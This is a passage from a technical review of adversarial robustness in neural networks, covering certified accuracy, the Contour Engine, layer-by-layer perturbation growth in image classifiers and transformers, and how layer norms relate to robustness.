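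An attack at 0.3 reduced the MaxMin network's accuracy to 34.0%, so the failure at that size is not due only to loose certificates. At least 63% of the test images were therefore classified correctly before the attack but not after it.

Still, the theorems do not predict the 79.0%. In the proof for weighted sums, the total change T doubles at each activation layer, which limits a four-layer MaxMin network on the AND data to a radius of 4/784, or about 0.005. On MNIST, the network certified most test images at 20 times this radius. Images of different digits usually differ in many pixels, not just one.

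Zhang and colleagues have explained the gap between MaxMin and distance networks in two ways. In 2021, they suspected that training was the main problem, because MaxMin networks need a slow correction step to keep their row sums within the limit. In 2022, they attributed the gap to limited expressiveness. The MNIST results fit both explanations. The 2022 paper supports the second by citing experiments on toy problems in which sorting larger groups brought significant benefits.

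Size may also be a reason. The MaxMin network needs 2.9 million basic operations per image, compared with 82.7 million for the distance network, so the two differ in both neuron and scale. The COLT network for CIFAR-10 is also small, at 6.9 million operations compared with 121 million for the distance network, because its training takes so much computation. COLT's result at 2/255 shows that a standard network can do very well without bounded row sums if the certificate is accurate enough.

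The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence about expressiveness, because a radius of 8/255 is only 6% of the maximum of 1/2, so the scores need not rise nearly as steeply as on MNIST. Generalisation may matter more. When Zhang and colleagues extended the 2022 training of the distance network to 3,000 epochs, certified accuracy stayed the same or fell, possibly because of overfitting. More expressive neurons would not fix overfitting, since an overfitted network can already represent the training data well enough. Fully connected networks also have to learn from the data that neighbouring pixels are related, which convolutional networks have built in. The SortNet paper leaves convolutional designs that exploit this to future work.

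Certified accuracy also depends on both how robust a network is and how much of that robustness one can prove. The true share of images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, these limits are 53.97% and 59.72% for CROWN-IBP, and 56.94% and 57.83% for SortNet with standard layers on top. SortNet has the higher certified accuracy, but the CROWN-IBP network may be more robust.

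## Attacks and layer-by-layer measurements

Bochkanov evaluates the Contour Engine only with attacks, which can give only an upper limit on a network's robustness. The Contour Engine is a complete network built around strong neurons, which combine minima and maxima.

### The Contour Engine

The network classifies digits in SVHN, a collection of 630,420 photographs of house numbers, each 32 × 32 pixels. Its first layer slides 50 filters of 6 × 6 pixels over the image at two scales. Bochkanov fixes these filters in advance, without using the labels. The resulting features go to ten separate columns, one for each digit. Each column has two layers of strong neurons, whose weights are all 0 or 1, and an output neuron that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

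With these weights, the strong layers don't enlarge a perturbation, so Bochkanov expects attackers to target the output neuron, which adds up signals from hundreds of strong neurons. As a possible replacement, he suggests the maximum of several weighted sums, each with a limit on its total absolute weight.

His attack computes how the error responds to each pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this 20 times, keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. The table shows the share of test images that each network misclassified for three values of ε, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

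| Network | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected convolutional network | 83.4% | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| Wong and Kolter's provable defence | 33.7% | 58.9% | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 55.6% | – |
| Adversarial training with domain adaptation | – | 46.8% | – |
| Interpolated adversarial training | – | – | 52.8% |
| Contour Engine | 21.6% | 34.1% | 51.1% |

Without an attack, the Contour Engine misclassified 4.8% of the images, compared with 4.0% for VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. Under attack, it beat the best alternative in the table by about 12 percentage points at the two smaller perturbation sizes, but by only 1.7 points at 0.03.

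Bochkanov took the figures for the other networks from three earlier papers, so the networks did not all face the same attack. He also doesn't give the other defences' error rates on unperturbed images. Without these, we can't tell, for example, how much of the 33.7% error rate at 0.01 came from the attack.

### How strong was the attack?

Twenty steps is a short attack. The adversarially trained network in Qian and Wegman's experiments kept losing accuracy well beyond 1,000 steps.

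Minima and maxima also make gradients a poor guide for an attacker. Suppose a neuron outputs the maximum of five features with values 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46. The gradient is nonzero only for the first feature, and lowering that one alone reduces the output by only 0.01. Lowering all five by 0.1 would reduce the output by 0.1, but the gradient doesn't show this. An attack with many steps can lower the features one after another, but it has to do this for hundreds of neurons at once.

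A network can look robust merely because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. For example, *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) reports results for an adversarially trained network that applies tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and then rounds its neurons' outputs to a few values. Under a direct attack, it classified 71.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 50.5% for the same architecture without rounding. Adversarial examples made for a different network should be less effective, but under those its accuracy was only 61.6%, compared with 65.6% for the network without rounding, so the direct attack had missed some adversarial examples.

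Bochkanov does not report testing the Contour Engine against transferred attacks. He has published its code, so others can run this test and try longer attacks.

### What the strong layers do not cover

The guarantee for strong neurons applies to perturbations of the features, not of the pixels. Bochkanov argues that the bounded weights of the feature layer's filters limit how much the layer amplifies perturbations. But the layer also divides all responses by the largest one, which can amplify a perturbation considerably in low-contrast images.

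Each filter's weights sum to zero, so it responds only to differences in brightness. Let A be the sum of its absolute weights, and suppose this sum is the same for all filters. If the light and dark pixels match a filter perfectly and differ in brightness by c, the response is cA/2. Changing every pixel by ε can change a response by εA. Dividing by a largest response of cA/2 turns this into

2ε/c

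even if the largest response itself stays the same. With full contrast, c = 1, a change of 0.01 per pixel can thus become a change of 0.02 in a feature. With c = 0.2, it can become 0.1. The strong neurons don't enlarge this change, but they don't reduce it either.

One could certify robustness for a particular image by bounding the change in the features, multiplying that bound by the total absolute weight of each output neuron, and comparing the result with the margin. Bochkanov doesn't report this calculation. The experiment also records only the final errors, so it doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from the strong neurons. Measuring the perturbation at every layer would help to answer this, and other researchers have done this on more conventional networks.

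### Absolute and relative change

Let h be the vector of a layer's outputs for the original input, and Δh its change under a perturbation. The absolute change is ‖Δh‖ and the relative change is ‖Δh‖/‖h‖. Whether a layer appears to amplify the perturbation can depend on which of these is measured. Multiplying every value by 10 makes the absolute change ten times as large but leaves the relative change the same. Subtracting 0.9 from a value of 1 leaves an absolute change of 0.01 the same but increases the relative change from 1% to 10%.

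*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) bounds the absolute L2 change at each layer by the layer's L2 constant times the change at the previous layer, then uses the relative L2 change as a practical estimate of sensitivity. But halving the weights of a layer with no bias terms halves its L2 constant and the absolute change, while the relative change stays the same. The paper also treats a constant above 1 as a sign that the layer amplifies the perturbation, although such a constant only means that the bound does not rule out amplification.

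### Amplification in image classifiers

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) measured the relative L1 change at each layer of Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet. The researchers wanted to explain why their denoisers, networks meant to reconstruct the original image from an adversarial one, often failed to restore the correct prediction even after removing most of the perturbation. The table gives results for perturbations of up to 16/255.

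| Treatment of the adversarial image | L1 pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder, trained to match the pixels | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net, trained to match the pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

Liao and colleagues found that a U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell slightly. On 30 adversarial images, the remaining error grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the error for untreated adversarial images and much higher than the error for images with Gaussian noise.

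They then trained the same U-net to match the classifier's scores for the original image instead of the image's pixels. The U-net's output differed from the original image by even more than the adversarial image did, but the change at the final layer was close to that from random noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. A perturbation's size at the input therefore poorly predicts its size at the output. Its direction matters more, as in random networks. The attacks targeted the classifier without its denoiser, so the 69.2% accuracy is not guaranteed against attacks that target both.

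Since the measure is relative, layers that scale up all their values can't explain the growth. The comparison with Gaussian noise is even more robust, because both changes at a given layer are divided by the same number, so the larger relative change is also larger in absolute terms.

### Rounding inside the network

Lin and colleagues measured the relative L2 change in networks that round each neuron's output to save memory and computation. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the change grew with depth, and grew faster with fewer bits per value. In a separate test on the first layer of a wide residual network, rounding to 3 bits reduced the change for small perturbations but increased it for perturbations above about 3/255.

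Rounding removes a small change when the values before and after it round to the same number, and enlarges it when they round to different numbers. Three bits allow eight values. If these are evenly spaced from 0 to 6, neighbouring values are 0.857 apart. An increase from 0.10 to 0.40 disappears, because both round to 0. An increase from 0.42 to 0.44 becomes an increase of 0.857, about 43 times as large.

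Lin and colleagues add a penalty during training that pulls the weight matrices towards orthogonal ones, to keep changes small before each rounding step. This can make the growth of perturbations less likely, but it can't give the network a finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small increase can push a value across a rounding threshold and change it by a full step. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants therefore can't certify the network's robustness.

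The benefit depended strongly on the attack. The one-step attack in the table moves every pixel by 8/255 in the direction given by the gradient, and the iterated attack takes repeated smaller steps. The networks with the penalty also round their neurons' outputs to 1 bit.

| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | No attack | One step | Iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 39% | 1% |
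| Penalty and rounding | 95.9% | 53% | 4% |
| Adversarial training | 91.6% | 52% | 43% |
| Adversarial training, penalty and rounding | 94.0% | 63% | 50% |

Without adversarial training, the penalty and rounding raised accuracy by 14 percentage points against the one-step attack, but by only 3 against the iterated one. Adding them to adversarial training raised accuracy against the iterated attack by 7 points. The penalty may therefore be a useful supplement to adversarial training, though it did little against the iterated attack without it.

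### Growth at a few layers

A network can amplify a perturbation a little at every layer or a lot at one. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) looked for concentrated growth to detect adversarial inputs. They measured the squared L2 change at each layer and divided it by the number of neurons. This measure is absolute, but copying a value into more neurons doesn't increase it. The amplification between two layers is the ratio of this measure at those layers.

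Yun and colleagues first estimated the amplification that harmless image transformations cause between each pair of neighbouring layers. Using this estimate as a reference partly makes up for the lack of a relative measure, because a layer that scales up all its values also amplifies harmless changes. On average across 12 combinations of dataset and network, amplification exceeded the reference somewhere in the network for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly transformed images. Under attack, the largest amplification made up about 70% of the sum of all amplifications.

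This share exaggerates the importance of a single layer, because amplifications multiply along the network instead of adding up. If nine transitions each amplify the perturbation by a factor of 2 and a tenth by a factor of 42, the tenth accounts for 70% of the sum, but the other nine together amplify the perturbation by a factor of 2⁹ = 512. The measurements show that attacks cause unusually strong growth at particular layers, but not that most of the total growth happens there.

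### Transformers

Attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so measurements are especially useful for transformers. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) studied a 12-layer BERT model trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. They replaced one token at a time with the most similar one in the vocabulary. For the five least disruptive replacements in each of 500 reviews, they measured the absolute L2 change after every layer. The average change grew with depth but fell at the last layer. They suggest that training for the review task makes the last layer behave more like a classifier. Such a layer may ignore differences that don't affect the label.

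BERT normalizes each token's vector after every block. This limits how much vector lengths differ between layers, but the normalization's learned scaling factors still allow some difference. The relative change may therefore have grown faster or more slowly than the absolute change.

Conti and colleagues ranked tokens by how much replacing them changed the model's input vectors. The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms mostly picked out the same tokens, with correlations of 0.99 between their frequency counts. The paper links this agreement to the equivalence of all norms on a finite-dimensional space. But equivalence is too weak to explain it, because in d dimensions the L1 norm can still be anywhere from 1 to d times the L-infinity norm. A more likely reason is that each replacement spreads its change over many coordinates in a similar way, which keeps the ratios between the norms nearly constant.

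*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) measures how similar the internal representations of clean and attacked images are, rather than the norm of their difference. In the image transformers it examines, the representations begin to diverge in layers 3 to 8, particularly in the blocks that process each token separately. Representations after residual connections stay more similar, even in late layers. In the worst case, a residual connection can double a perturbation, but it also carries the original signal forward. If a block adds only a small change to a large signal, the sum still resembles the clean representation.

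*Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) uses a different protocol to study transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. The typical L2 norm of the input noise is a chosen multiple of the length of each token's vector, but the change at the output is measured as an absolute L2 distance before the final normalization. If one model's output vectors are twice as long as another's, its distance can be twice as large even when both models are equally sensitive in relative terms. The protocol also records the change in prediction error and task accuracy, which doesn't depend on the length of the internal vectors.

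### Layer norms after adversarial training

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, found that robust networks did not have smaller layer norms, although one might expect them to if growth through the layers makes networks fragile. They computed each convolution's exact L-infinity norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any of its filters, for four convolutional architectures. After three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the norms were comparable to or larger than those of ordinarily trained networks. The difference was especially large in ResNet-18 and SENet-18, although adversarial training had made both far more robust at 8/255.

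Batch normalization makes such comparisons hard to interpret. Doubling the weights of a convolution doubles its norm, but it also doubles the spread of its outputs. The batch normalization that follows divides by this spread, so the network computes the same function. A convolution's norm alone is therefore a poor measure of how far a perturbation grows.

Liang and Huang also tried to reduce the norms directly, with three kinds of penalty or limit. None made the networks appreciably robust at 4/255. At 1/255 the results were mixed. Under attack, ResNet-18 classified 37.0% of the images correctly without a penalty, 38.9% with a weak penalty on the L-infinity norms and 20.0% with a stronger one. In some networks, the penalty on the convolutions made the constants of the batch normalization layers explode, which Liang and Huang interpret as compensation. This is consistent with how batch normalization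 works, since halving a convolution's weights halves the spread of its outputs and so doubles the factor by which normalization multiplies them.

In another experiment, they held the norms of the batch normalization layers at 5, but robustness hardly improved. A factor of 5 per layer is still a very loose limit. Over the 17 convolutional layers on the main path of ResNet-18, it allows normalization alone to amplify a perturbation by a factor of about 760 billion. The experiment is therefore consistent with the results for nonexpansive networks.

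Liang and Huang's criticism of strictly constrained networks needs a similar qualification. They attacked a published network whose layers have L2 constants of at most 1, and its accuracy was only 8.4% under L-infinity perturbations of size 8/255. Measured in the L2 norm, such a perturbation can be about 12 times as large as the commonly used radius of 36/255. The result shows that an L2 constraint may help little against L-infinity attacks, but it doesn't show that the constraint fails against L2 attacks.

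### Robust networks with large Lipschitz constants

Large layer norms don't imply that the network has a large Lipschitz constant. Liang and Huang prove this with layers that block each other. Suppose that the first layer multiplies one input by 100 and the other by 0, and the second layer multiplies the first value by 0 and the second by 100. Both layers have a norm of 100 in all three norms, so the product of the layer norms is 10,000. But the output is always zero, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0. IBP gives the correct answer here because it tracks each neuron separately.

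They also prove that a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. The proof assumes that images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, so the regions within ε of each class don't overlap. A network can then approximate the correct label throughout these regions as closely as needed. Their classifier outputs one number and chooses the nearest label, so a close enough approximation gives full accuracy under every perturbation of size ε.

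The proof makes the Lipschitz constant large by adding a steep step far away from the images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but the network must also produce outputs that differ by at least 1 at two points outside this range, one with all coordinates equal to 3 and the other with all coordinates equal to 3.001. The L-infinity distance between the points is 0.001, so the constant is at least 1,000, and moving them closer together makes it as large as desired. No permitted perturbation can reach the step, so it does not affect robustness. Clipping all inputs to the range from 0 to 1 would remove the step without changing any prediction on valid images.

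The steep region can also lie among valid images, for instance between two classes or in patterns that never occur in photographs. The robustness of a given prediction depends on how much the scores can change within ε of that image. Liang and Huang call the corresponding constant local, as opposed to the global constant for all inputs.

This is consistent with the margin rule, under which a large Lipschitz constant alone does not show whether a network is robust. In principle, robustness does not require a large constant. If images from different classes are more than 2ε apart in the L-infinity norm, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is nonexpansive (its Lipschitz constant is at most 1), has a certified radius above ε at every image, but it requires knowing all the images in advance.

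Adversarial training lowers the error on perturbed training images without requiring small slopes away from the data or small norms in any layer. Certifying the resulting network requires bounds for the neighbourhood of each image, and these can also be very loose, as Mao and colleagues found for IBP.
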